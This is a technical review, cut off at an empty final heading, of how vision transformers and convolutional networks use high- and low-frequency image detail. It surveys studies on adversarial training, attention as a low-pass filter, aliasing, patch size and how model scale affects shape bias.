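A model's performance may drop little without fine detail because the model never learned to use it. Researchers can test for this by showing the model only the fine detail.

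Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, compared a ViT-B with two ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViT-B scored 82.0%, ResNet-101 81.6% and ResNet-50 79.8%. ViT-B also beat both ResNets on low-pass filtered images, but it did worse than both on high-pass filtered ones. Lack of capacity can't easily explain the weaker high-pass result, since ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues suggest that stacked self-attention layers act like a repeated low-pass filter.

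They then tested three modified transformers of similar size: Swin-B and Twins-SVT-L, which process the image at several scales, and ConViT-B, which includes an operation resembling convolution. All three matched ViT-B on low-pass images and beat it on high-pass ones. A transformer can therefore use self-attention and still be good at fine detail.

Training also changed how much the models relied on high frequencies. Training ViT-B on a convolutional network's predictions, a technique called distillation, raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, mainly because it got better at using high frequencies. Among data augmentation methods, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, helped most on low-pass images and least on high-pass ones. RandAugment, which applies random distortions, did the reverse. If a transformer is trained with CutMix and a ResNet is not, a filter test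 comparing them partly measures the effect of CutMix.

To improve the use of fine detail directly, Bai and colleagues trained ViT-B on images with adversarial high-frequency changes. For an image *x* with label *y*, the training objective was

$$L(x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon}\left[\alpha L(x+H(\delta),y)+\beta D(x+H(\delta),x)\right]$$

*L* is the classification loss, *δ* is the change to the image, and *H* keeps only its high frequencies. *D* measures how much the model's predictions for the original and altered images differ. The inner maximisation searches for a harmful change that alters no pixel by more than *ε*, here 2 grey levels. The model then learns to classify both images correctly. The settings *α* = 3 and *β* = 0.01 put most of the weight on getting the label right. The first 200 of 300 passes through the data used this method, and the rest used ordinary training.

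High-frequency changes raised ViT-B's accuracy from 82.0% to 83.0% and improved its performance on high-pass images, while low-frequency changes gave 81.9%. Changes at all frequencies gave 83.2%, so the researchers adopted that simpler version, which they call HAT. Extra computation doesn't account for the full gain, since ordinary training with the same amount of computation reached only 82.4%.

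HAT helped a plain transformer more than a convolutional network, as expected if plain transformers are weak at fine detail. It added 1.2 points to ViT-B, 0.5 to Swin-B and 0.4 to a ResNet-50. It added 7.1 points to a ViT-B trained on an eighth of ImageNet, where the weakness may be worse. This evidence is indirect because adversarial training can also help by reducing overfitting, which matters most when data are scarce.

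Before HAT, ViT-B classified high-pass images poorly, but its heatmap showed high sensitivity to high-frequency stripes. After HAT, it was less sensitive to those stripes, and its accuracy on stylised images, whose local texture no longer matches the object, rose from 21.8% to 24.7%. So a plain ViT can be sensitive to high-frequency disturbances even though it uses fine detail poorly, and learning to use that detail better can make a model more robust.

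### Matching the training recipe

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier comparisons set a small ResNet-50 against a much larger ViT-B and trained the two differently. They instead compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters that needs no extra pretraining data, with a ResNet-50 with 25 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy and the ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

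Most of the adversarial gap disappeared when the models were matched. Under a standard suite of attacks limited to about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%, a gap of about 4 points. In Shao and colleagues' unmatched comparison, ViT-B/16 scored 39.8% and a ResNet-50 scored 13.2% under the same suite at the same strength, a gap of about 27 points.

With adversarial training, the remaining difference was due to the activation function. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use a smooth function called GELU. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ReLU scored 32.3% under a strong attack. With GELU it scored 40.3%, the same as DeiT-S.

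Augmentation also made a ResNet-50 more robust to texture patches, which are small patterned squares designed to mislead a model. Under this attack, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 19.7%. Adding CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its score to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment as well raised it to 52.4%.

However, the transformer still did better on images unlike the training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues tested corrupted photographs (with noise, blur, weather effects and compression), stylised images, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that models often misclassify. They tried several training recipes for the ResNet and also distilled each model from the other. All columns give accuracy in percent except corruption error, where lower is better.

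| Model | ImageNet | Corruption error | Stylised images | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 75.7 | 52.3 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, distilled from DeiT-S | 76.7 | 54.2 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 49.3 | 11.9 | 10.9 |

Bai, Mei and colleagues conclude that self-attention is the key to transformers' robustness advantage and that training choices have only subtle effects, but their results suggest larger effects. The best training recipe closes 57% of the gap on corrupted photographs and 53% on stylised images, though only 34% on ImageNet-A. The rest is harder to attribute to training, because distilling either model into the other did not transfer its level of robustness. DeiT-S also kept an advantage after 300 passes through the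 training data, with a corruption error of 42.8, compared with 45.8 for a larger ResNet-101 of similar accuracy.

None of these tests isolates a frequency band. The corruptions include both low-frequency effects such as fog and high-frequency ones such as noise, so the remaining advantage may not come from relying less on fine detail.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticised this way of matching because cutting DeiT's usual 300 training passes to 100 and removing some of its regularisation made it perform well below its best. Shao and colleagues' results lend some support to the criticism. Under the same attack suite, the DeiT-S with shortened training scored 22.1%, while a fully trained DeiT-S distilled from a convolutional network scored 43.1%. Matching recipes can therefore hide a transformer's advantage if the recipe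 suits the ResNet better. But the gap between these scores also shows how much robustness depends on training, since the architecture barely changed.

Pinto and colleagues instead used the training recipe that each model's developers had chosen. They compared ViT and Swin transformers with two convolutional families, BiT and ConvNeXt, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt borrows many design and training choices from transformers but has no self-attention.

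One test measured simplicity bias, the tendency to learn the easiest cue and ignore others. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. Both architectures relied almost entirely on the digit. Randomising the digits at test time reduced nearly every model's accuracy to about 48%, no better than guessing between the two classes. Randomising the photographs left accuracy above 99% for all models except ViT-L/16, which scored 95.7%.

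A test of reliance on backgrounds used images with the original background replaced. Accuracy was lower when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. The difference was 2.9 to 3.6 points for ConvNeXt, 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers and 4.5 to 7.0 for BiT.

The texture test used cue-conflict images and counted an answer as correct if it matched the shape rather than the texture. ViT-L/16 did best, at 47%. ViT-B/16 scored 31%, the ConvNeXts 31% to 37%, and the Swin transformers 27% to 30%. The two ViTs differed by 16 points, while ViT-B/16 and the similarly sized ConvNeXt-B scored almost the same. These experiments don't measure frequency reliance either, but they are evidence against the broader claim that self-attention makes a model rely less on superficial cues.

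### How much of the difference is architecture?

More recent comparisons show differences among transformers and among convolutional networks, not a neat split between the two. *Family Matters* (2025) tested seven models as they adapted continually to a stream of corrupted images with part of each image's content hidden. With low frequencies hidden, two ConvNeXts collapsed to near-chance performance once the stream reached blurred images, while ViT-L/16 remained stable. ViT-B/16 and the older convolutional networks fell in between. The collapse may overstate ConvNeXt's dependence on low frequencies, because adapting badly to one corruption can also hurt a model's performance on the next.

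A transformer's reliance on high frequencies also depends on its patch size. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring test images made almost every tested model (ResNet, BiT or ViT) more likely to classify by shape and to make the same mistakes as people. The effect was particularly strong for CLIP-type transformers with patches 14 pixels wide, compared with those with patches 32 pixels wide. The suggested reason is that smaller patches bias a transformer towards fine texture. If so, some transformers use a good deal of fine detail.

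When the training data are the same, differences between convolutional networks and transformers can be very small. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested recognition of objects broken into fragments. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, with no significant difference. The test measures how well models join pieces of an outline, so it is only indirect evidence about frequency reliance. Burgert and colleagues similarly found that modern training alone brought a ResNet-50 almost level with a ViT when they disrupted local shape.

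Architecture seems to explain why a plain ViT is worse at using fine detail alone. The deficit appears with matched augmentation, and it shrinks or vanishes when designers add convolution-like operations or processing at several scales. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet front end also changed the response to high-frequency attacks far more than extra pretraining did. The important factor is how a model takes in and combines neighbouring pixels, which varies among transformers.

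Training and model size explain much of the remaining difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks. Using a large pretrained ResNet closes three quarters or more of the gap in sensitivity to stripes, and a better training recipe closes about half of the gap on corrupted and stylised images. These shares come from different tests and can't be added together, but they make it unsafe to attribute a difference between a standard ResNet-50 and a large pretrained ViT to self-attention.

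A better experiment would start from models distilled from the same teacher. *DINOv3* (2025) describes ConvNeXt students distilled from the same 7-billion-parameter transformer as the family's smaller ViTs. These students did much better than supervised ConvNeXts on unfamiliar kinds of images. On a task that labels every pixel, the smallest student scored 42.7, compared with 24.8 for its supervised counterpart. Because the architecture was held fixed, these gains came from training, but they don't measure which frequencies the students use.

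Some evidence suggests that the architectures still differ after this training. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) tracked how a model's internal description of an image changes from layer to layer. The changes were smoother in the DINOv3 ConvNeXt than in supervised ConvNeXts, but less smooth than in the ViTs. Running the same low-pass and high-pass tests on both sets of students would show whether they also differ in their use of fine detail.

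## Which parts of the architecture change the frequencies a model uses?

Plain vision transformers do badly on images that contain only fine detail. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because stacked self-attention layers act like a repeated low-pass filter. A proof supports this idea, and measurements on trained networks partly agree with it. But the proof and the measurements concern differences between tokens, and much of the fine detail in a photograph is smaller than the image patch a token represents.

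### Self-attention as an average

Self-attention scores every pair of tokens and applies the softmax function to each row of scores. Softmax makes every weight positive and makes each row sum to one, so each new token is a weighted average of the old ones, multiplied by a learned matrix called the value weights. Suppose there are only two tokens, each holding a single number, and the attention weights are

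$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

If both tokens hold 1, the output is still (1, 1). If they hold 1 and −1, the first becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the second becomes −0.2. Three such layers shrink the difference to 0.2³ = 0.008 of its original size. Every other pair combines these two patterns. For example, (5, 1) has an average of 3 and a deviation of 2 on either side, so three layers turn it into (3.016, 2.984).

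Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general version. For any softmax matrix *A* and a signal *z* with one value per token,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|\mathcal{HC}[A^t z]\|_2}{\|\mathcal{DC}[A^t z]\|_2}=0$$

Here *t* is the number of layers, DC is the part of the signal that is the same in every token, and HC is everything else. The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which implies that such a matrix preserves the constant pattern while all other patterns eventually die away. The paper extends the result to layers with different attention weights.

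The theorem describes an endless stack of bare attention layers. For a single layer, the paper gives an upper bound:

$$\|\mathcal{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\|_F\le\sqrt{\frac{ne^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\;\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F$$

*X* holds the *n* tokens, SA(*X*) is the layer's output, *α* is the largest attention score in absolute value, and ‖*W*ᵥ‖ is the most the value weights can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1. With 196 tokens and *α* = 1, it is about 2.7, so the bound guarantees that the differences between tokens shrink only if ‖*W*ᵥ‖ is below about 0.37. A single layer in a trained network may therefore increase these differences.

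In this proof, "high frequency" also has an unusual meaning. It covers everything except the average, even a change in brightness that spans the whole picture, and doesn't depend on where the tokens are. For example, four tokens in a row might show fur, wall, fur and wall. If each token gives a weight of 0.45 to each token of its own kind, including itself, and 0.05 to each of the other kind, one layer shrinks the fastest pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), only to 0.8 of its size but erases the slower pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). This happens because attention averages tokens that match each other, whether or not they are neighbours.

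### Residual connections and trained networks

Transformers add each layer's input to its output, which is called a residual connection. In the two-token example, (1, 1) then becomes (2, 2) and (1, −1) becomes (1.2, −1.2). Relative to the average, the difference shrinks to 0.6 of its size per layer, instead of 0.2 without the residual connection. After three layers, it is 0.216 of its original size instead of 0.008.

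Wang and colleagues accept that residual connections can keep the differences from vanishing, but argue that dilution with depth is inevitable. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) shows that it isn't, because the value weights can be negative. If these weights multiply every token by −0.5, a layer with a residual connection scales the average by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the difference by 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Relative to the average, the difference grows by a factor of 1.8 per layer.

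In general, such a layer scales each pattern by 1 + *λ*ₕ*λ*ₐ, where *λ*ₐ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix and *λ*ₕ is an eigenvalue of the combined value and output weights. With depth, the pattern with the largest factor comes to dominate. This analysis repeats one fixed layer and leaves out normalisation and the MLP, the network that processes each token separately after attention.

Dovonon and colleagues also measured trained models and found that tokens became more alike with depth in four ImageNet transformers, but less alike in a small transformer trained on CIFAR images. So smoothing seems common in ImageNet models, although it isn't mathematically inevitable.

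Wang and colleagues tried to counteract the smoothing with AttnScale, which splits the attention matrix into a uniform average and a remainder, then multiplies the remainder by a learned factor. In the two-token example, a factor of 5 would restore the difference to its full size. AttnScale raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 12-layer DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%, and of a 24-layer version from 80.5% to 81.1%. The learned factors were larger in deeper layers, as expected if smoothing accumulates. However, the small gains suggest that smoothing reduces these models' accuracy only slightly.

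*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) measured which layers of a trained network smooth their input. Park and Kim trained a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, ViT-Ti, with the same kind of data augmentation. After each block, they took the Fourier transform of the feature map, the grid of values that a layer outputs, and compared the amplitude at the highest frequency with the amplitude at zero frequency.

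In the transformer, the MLPs raised the relative amplitude of the highest frequency. Attention almost always lowered it, except in the early layers, where attention raised it too. The ResNet's convolutions tended to amplify high frequencies. When Park and Kim added noise limited to one frequency band, the ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the transformer to low-frequency noise.

Park and Kim conclude that attention is a low-pass filter and convolution is a high-pass filter. The early layers don't fit this rule, and the MLPs partly undo the effect of attention. Park and Kim also point out that a proof about the softmax matrix doesn't guarantee that a whole attention block behaves like a low-pass filter.

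### Convolutions can blur or sharpen

A convolution can be either kind of filter, depending on its weights. Take a row of *n* pixels with the stripe pattern cos(2π*fx*/*n*), where *x* is the position and *f* the number of cycles per image. The filter [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each pixel with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The result is the same stripe pattern multiplied by

$$H_{\text{blur}}(f)=\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\tfrac{2\pi f}{n}\right)=\cos^2\tfrac{\pi f}{n}$$

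The filter [−1, 2, −1] subtracts both neighbours from twice the pixel, which gives

$$H_{\text{detail}}(f)=2-2\cos\tfrac{2\pi f}{n}=4\sin^2\tfrac{\pi f}{n}$$

For a row of 224 pixels, the two filters multiply stripes by these amounts:

| Cycles per image | [1, 2, 1]/4 | [−1, 2, −1] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 56 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 84 | 0.15 | 3.41 |
| 112 | 0 | 4 |

The first filter blurs the image. The second removes flat areas and amplifies detail, so adding its output to the image sharpens it. The second filter can do this only because some of its weights are negative. A filter with only positive weights, such as those a softmax produces, always responds most strongly to a constant image.

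Kernel size, the width of the filter, may also affect which frequencies a model uses. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) simulated convolutions and self-attention with random weights on a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Small kernels passed some middle and high frequencies as well as low ones, while large kernels and self-attention behaved more like low-pass filters.

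Yun and colleagues define frequency by the graph that links the patches. Attention links every patch to every other, and on such a graph all patterns except the constant one have the same frequency. The simulation of attention can therefore only separate the average from everything else, as in the proof by Wang and colleagues. Trained kernels may also behave differently from random ones.

### Aliasing

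Convolutional networks usually shrink the feature map several times, for example by keeping only every second position. Doing this to a row of 224 pixels leaves 112 samples, which can represent at most 56 cycles. Stripes at 100 cycles then turn into stripes at 112 − 100 = 12 cycles, which later layers can't distinguish from a real coarse pattern. Because of this effect, called aliasing, a network can respond to very fine detail through filters that seem to detect coarse patterns.

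Anti-aliasing means blurring before downsampling. The filter [1, 2, 1]/4 reduces the stripes at 100 cycles to 3% of their strength, while a real pattern at 12 cycles keeps 97%. The filter works less well near the limit, where a false pattern from 60 cycles keeps 44% of its strength and real detail at 52 cycles falls to 56%.

Average pooling, which replaces a small window with its mean, is a simple form of anti-aliasing. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50s that differed only in the pooling near the input, then added random noise to the test images. Average pooling beat the usual max pooling, which keeps the largest value in the window, on all five datasets, by margins from 0.7 points on bird species to 15.8 points on aircraft models. Averaging four values cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter, while the maximum tends to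 be a value that the noise has raised.

The noise in this test has equal power at every frequency, so about 92% of its power within the largest disc that fits in the spectrum lies above 32 cycles per image. The gains are therefore mostly evidence of lower sensitivity to high frequencies, rather than lower reliance on them.

### The token grid carries at most 7 cycles

The attention argument applies only to variation across the token grid. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image is 14 tokens wide, so the grid can represent at most 7 cycles across the image. Radial frequencies up to 7 cycles account for 0.4% of the coefficients up to 112 cycles, but about 41% of the energy under the 1/*f*² rule. All finer detail reaches the transformer through the contents of individual tokens.

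Smoothing across tokens can preserve this finer detail. Stripes at 56 cycles per image repeat every 4 pixels, so they fit exactly four times into each patch. If they cover the whole image, every patch contains the same stripes, which contribute equally to every token. For attention, this is the constant pattern (1, 1), which averaging leaves unchanged. A gradual change in brightness from left to right is one of the coarsest patterns in an image, but it differs between tokens, so the "low-pass filter" weakens it.

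The patch embedding in a ViT-B doesn't have to lose detail when patches are 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch contains 768 numbers across three colour channels, and each token also holds 768. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a ViT-B with patches of that size has to discard some of the information.

*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) measured how much detail remains in practice in the image encoder of Qwen3.8, a model that answers questions about pictures. The encoder processes 16-pixel patches in transformer blocks, then merges each group of four into one token that covers 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers trained linear decoders on 2,560 image regions to reconstruct each region from its token, and tested them on 512 others. They defined the cut-off as the frequency at which the decoder's R², the share of variation it explains, first crosses one half.

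After the patch embedding, the cut-off was 16 cycles per token, the highest frequency that 32 pixels can carry. After the full encoder, it fell to 0.77, or one cycle every 42 pixels. Merging patches without the transformer blocks gave a cut-off of 8.63, so the blocks account for much of the loss.

Another test reversed the light and dark stripes of a pattern with two cycles per token. The cosine distance between the tokens for the two versions (0 for the same direction, 2 for opposite directions) fell from 1.42 after the patch embedding to 0.07 at the end of the model.

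The transformer blocks therefore remove much of the exact pattern from the token, or at least encode it in a way that a linear decoder can't recover. Other information about fine detail survives. When a strip ten tokens wide contained 6 to 20 small shapes, a linear classifier on the final tokens counted them with 100% accuracy. Twenty shapes in such a strip repeat about twice per token, which is well above the cut-off.

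The language model that received these tokens was correct at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but never when there were more. The encoder's output contained the count, but the rest of the model failed to use it.

Enlarging an image spreads each detail over more tokens. AllSpark used each image's frequency spectrum and the measured cut-off to choose how much to enlarge it, within a limit on the number of tokens. This raised average accuracy on 29 benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.7 points in four vision-language models.

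### Patch size

Larger patches make the token grid coarser. Across a 224-pixel image, the grid carries at most 3.5 cycles with 32-pixel patches and 14 with 8-pixel patches. Separately trained models can also differ in other ways, so *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) trained a single transformer on patches from 8 to 48 pixels wide. Each training step used a random patch size and resized the patch-embedding weights to fit, while the transformer layers used the same weights at every size.

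On images with conflicting shape and texture, larger patches gave FlexiViT a higher shape bias, mainly because it became worse at recognising texture rather than much better at recognising shape. Ordinary transformers trained only on 16-pixel or 30-pixel patches had similar shape biases to FlexiViT at those sizes, so FlexiViT's training on random patch sizes doesn't explain the result.

Larger patches also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Beyer and colleagues cite ImageNet accuracies of 85.6% for a ViT-B with 8-pixel patches and 79.1% for one with 32-pixel patches. The model with smaller patches has about the same number of parameters but needs 18 times as much computation, because it processes far more tokens.

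### Single design choices under noise

The noise study by Kim and colleagues also covers patch size. They ranked 1,174 pretrained models by ImageNet accuracy, added noise to the images and ranked the models again. They then compared models that differed in one design choice and counted a model as robust if it rose in the ranking. By this measure, larger patches improved robustness. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three ViT-B models with the same pretraining recipe.

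| Patch size | Without noise | With noise | Places gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 pixels | 85.8 | 73.5 | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.5 | 71.2 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7 | 65.3 | 327 |

The model with 32-pixel patches gained the most places in the ranking, but it started much lower and so had more places to gain. It also lost the most accuracy, 15.4 points compared with 12.3 for the model with 8-pixel patches. The study has seven matched pairs of models with 16- and 32-pixel patches. The 16-pixel model was more accurate under noise in all seven pairs and kept a larger share of its original accuracy in six. These results don't support the claim that larger patches make a transformer more robust to noise.

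Kim and colleagues also prove that doubling the width of the first filter cuts the noise energy to about a quarter, provided the filter is low-pass. A patch embedding may not meet this condition, because some of its many filters may respond to fine detail. Even a perfect blur would remove useful detail along with the noise. The evidence is better for convolutional networks. When the researchers trained ResNet-50s with different first filters on five small datasets, wider filters improved accuracy under noise.

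Lower input resolution had a more consistent effect in transformers. The study includes twelve pairs of models that differ in resolution, mostly 224 versus 384 pixels. The lower-resolution model was more accurate under noise in nine pairs, although it was less accurate on clean images in all twelve. The largest difference under noise was for a ViT-Ti, which scored 40.3% at 224 pixels and 30.5% at 384.

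Image preprocessing also matters. CLIP transformers fell in the ranking under noise, while supervised transformers with the same architecture rose. CLIP's preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.27, while the supervised models' divides them by 0.5, so a given amount of noise is nearly twice as large when it reaches a CLIP network.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the original CLIP model on photographs of pets with two sets of preprocessing constants. Its accuracy under noise was 70.2% with CLIP's own constants and 77.3% with the other set. A supervised ViT scored 89.2% with the other set, so preprocessing explains only part of the difference between the two models.

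### Frequency information from layer to layer

If attention gradually removed fine detail, high-frequency information should fall most in later layers. *Beyond Compression* tested the output of three transformers at several depths, using 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table gives the linear probe's score on ImageNet, which is the correlation between predicted and true energy, averaged over the twelve frequency bands.

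| Model | Patch embedding | Middle | Last layer | Final output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The low scores after the patch embedding are weak evidence about individual tokens. *Beyond Compression* interprets them as a sign that the embedding acts as a low-pass filter, but the study averages all tokens before applying the probe. Because the embedding is linear, this is equivalent to embedding the average patch. For ViT-L/14, which cuts the image into a 16 by 16 grid, this average cancels every stripe pattern except those whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both multiples of 16. A linear probe on a linear embedding also can't compute energy, which is the square of a coefficient's size.

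The correlation fell by 17% to 27% from the middle to the last layer across the models and both datasets. The fall was roughly uniform across frequencies, so it doesn't look like a low-pass filter acting on the image. However, the test may miss a moderate loss specific to high frequencies because the bands are not independent. Their shares of the energy add up to 1, and a probe that detects only how blurred a picture is could predict several bands at once.

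The final step had almost no effect in CLIP, where a learned projection maps the image into the space it shares with text. The small change matched that from random projections of the same size. In DINOv2, the correlation fell from 0.60 for the average of the last layer's patch tokens to 0.51 for its class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. The loss was larger at low frequencies than at high ones. This drop reflects a difference between two readouts of the same layer, and it shows that the class token carries less readable frequency information than the patch average, especially about coarse structure.

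The results for CLIP and DINOv2 are compatible with the much sharper loss in Qwen3.8 because the probes tested different things. The Qwen3.8 decoders had to reconstruct the pattern, including the position of each stripe, while the probes in *Beyond Compression* had to predict only the amount of energy in each band.

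## Does scale make models more shape-biased?

ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, has a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most models. Some commentators argue, mainly from this result, that heavy reliance on fine detail is a fault of small convolutional networks and disappears as models grow.

Larger models tend to have a higher shape bias, but training data, patch size and fine-tuning also affect the score, and few studies change only one of these. A high score also doesn't show that a model has stopped using fine detail.

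### Large training sets and ViT-22B

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The models' training sets ranged from 1 million to about 1 billion images, and larger training sets had the biggest effect on accuracy. Standard convolutional networks pretrained on 14 million, 300 million and 940 million images all beat a small transformer trained on 1 million.

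That result concerns accuracy on altered images, not shape bias. Transformers were more shape-biased than most standard convolutional networks, but no model was as shape-biased as people.

Some of the highest shape-bias scores came from small models. The study included five ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. Shape bias rose with the strength of the adversarial training, and these networks outscored nearly every other model. They were also more fragile in other ways. Rotating an image by 90 degrees, which hardly troubles people, cut their accuracy by 50%.

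The best-known evidence that scale increases shape bias comes from ViT-22B. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained it to predict labels for about 4 billion images from JFT, a Google collection with 30,000 possible labels. They used images 224 pixels wide, split into patches 14 pixels wide, and made about three passes through the collection. They then fine-tuned (further trained) copies of the model on ImageNet at widths of 224, 384 and 560 pixels.

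All three copies (224, 384 and 560 pixels) had a higher shape bias than any earlier model. The 384-pixel copy scored 87%, and the paper shows the other two scores only in a plot. Since the paper presents 87% as the record, going from 224 to 384 pixels evidently didn't lower the score. The 384-pixel copy also came closest to human accuracy on altered images, but the 560-pixel copy made the most human-like errors.

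ViT-22B had far more parameters and far more training images than most of the models it beat, so we can't tell from its score how much each contributed. Isolating the effect of model size would require comparing it with a smaller transformer trained on the same images and fine-tuned the same way.

### Changing only the size

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) provides better evidence about size. It reports the shape bias of supervised and CLIP-trained ViTs and ConvNeXts of several sizes. The table gives the scores in percent.

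| Model | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | 31.6 | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Supervised ViT | 35.0 | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | – | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| CLIP ViT | – | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |

All the supervised models used ImageNet-21k for pretraining and ImageNet for fine-tuning, so the data stay the same along each supervised row. As the ViT grows from 22 million to 632 million parameters, its score rises by 22 points, or about 4.6 points per doubling in size. The ConvNeXt row also has a Tiny model, which scored 28.1%. From Tiny to Huge, ConvNeXt's score rises by about 3.7 points per doubling.

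Extrapolating the ViT trend to 22 billion parameters gives a shape bias of roughly 80%, not far below ViT-22B's 87%. This suggests that size could account for much of ViT-22B's score, although the extrapolation is long and the training data differ.

In the CLIP rows, model size and data change together because the Base models were trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the larger ones on 2 billion. The paper's main text gives 46.4% as the maximum for a CLIP ViT, but that is the figure for the Base model, and the Huge model reached 58.5%.

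The CLIP rows also count against the idea that texture bias is specific to convolutional networks. The Huge ConvNeXt scored 8.5 points higher than the Huge ViT with just over half as many parameters. Filter width may matter too. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) found a much higher shape bias in a convolutional network with very wide filters than in a version with 3 by 3 filters or a Swin transformer of similar overall design. The paper attributes the difference to how much of the image a layer can combine at once. Swin restricts attention to local windows, while a plain ViT's attention covers the whole image.

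The size trend has exceptions. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public web collection. The larger model, ViT-L/14, had a shape bias of 54%, nine percentage points lower than the smaller ViT-B/32. The paper concludes that size alone doesn't explain CLIP's shape bias.

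But these models also differ in patch size, 14 pixels against 32, and larger patches raise shape bias. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), a longer paper by the same researchers, reports a shape bias of 57.5% for a CLIP ViT-B/32 and 47.3% for a CLIP ViT-B/16. These two models are about the same size, yet the gap is as large as in the LAION comparison. A larger model can therefore score lower because of its smaller patches, even if size itself raises shape bias.

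Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found another exception. Shape bias was 65.6% for an EVA-CLIP model with 5 billion parameters and 58.3% for one with 8 billion. The larger model identified either the shape or the texture slightly more often, so it wasn't worse at the task overall. But its input images were 448 pixels wide, and high resolution can lower shape bias.

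### Why scores for CLIP disagree

Published scores for CLIP models range from about 20% to 67%. Most of this variation seems to come from differences between the models themselves.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested OpenAI's original CLIP models with three kinds of text prompt: the class name alone, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and an average over 80 templates. The choice of prompt hardly mattered for ViT-L/14, whose shape bias ranged from 60.2% to 61.0%. The shape bias of CLIP's ResNet-50 ranged from 19.7% to 21.0%, slightly below the 22.3% of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so training on captions is evidently not enough to produce a strong shape bias.

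Tu and colleagues, however, report a strong shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders. Their sample includes both ResNets and ConvNeXts. Vishniakov and colleagues also tested CLIP ConvNeXts, which scored between 46% and 67%. The two findings are compatible if most of the high scores in Tu and colleagues' sample came from ConvNeXts.

For ViT-L/14, one group reports a shape bias of about 60% using OpenAI's weights, and the other two each report about 54% using models trained on LAION.

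Differences in scoring can also produce gaps between papers. Gavrikov and colleagues pool decisions across all images, while Vishniakov and colleagues average the category scores. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median category score. If a model makes 90 shape and 10 texture decisions in one category, and 2 shape and 8 texture decisions in another, pooling gives 92 / 110, or 84%, but averaging the two category scores (90% and 20%) gives 55%. A difference of a few points between papers may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

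### More images or longer training

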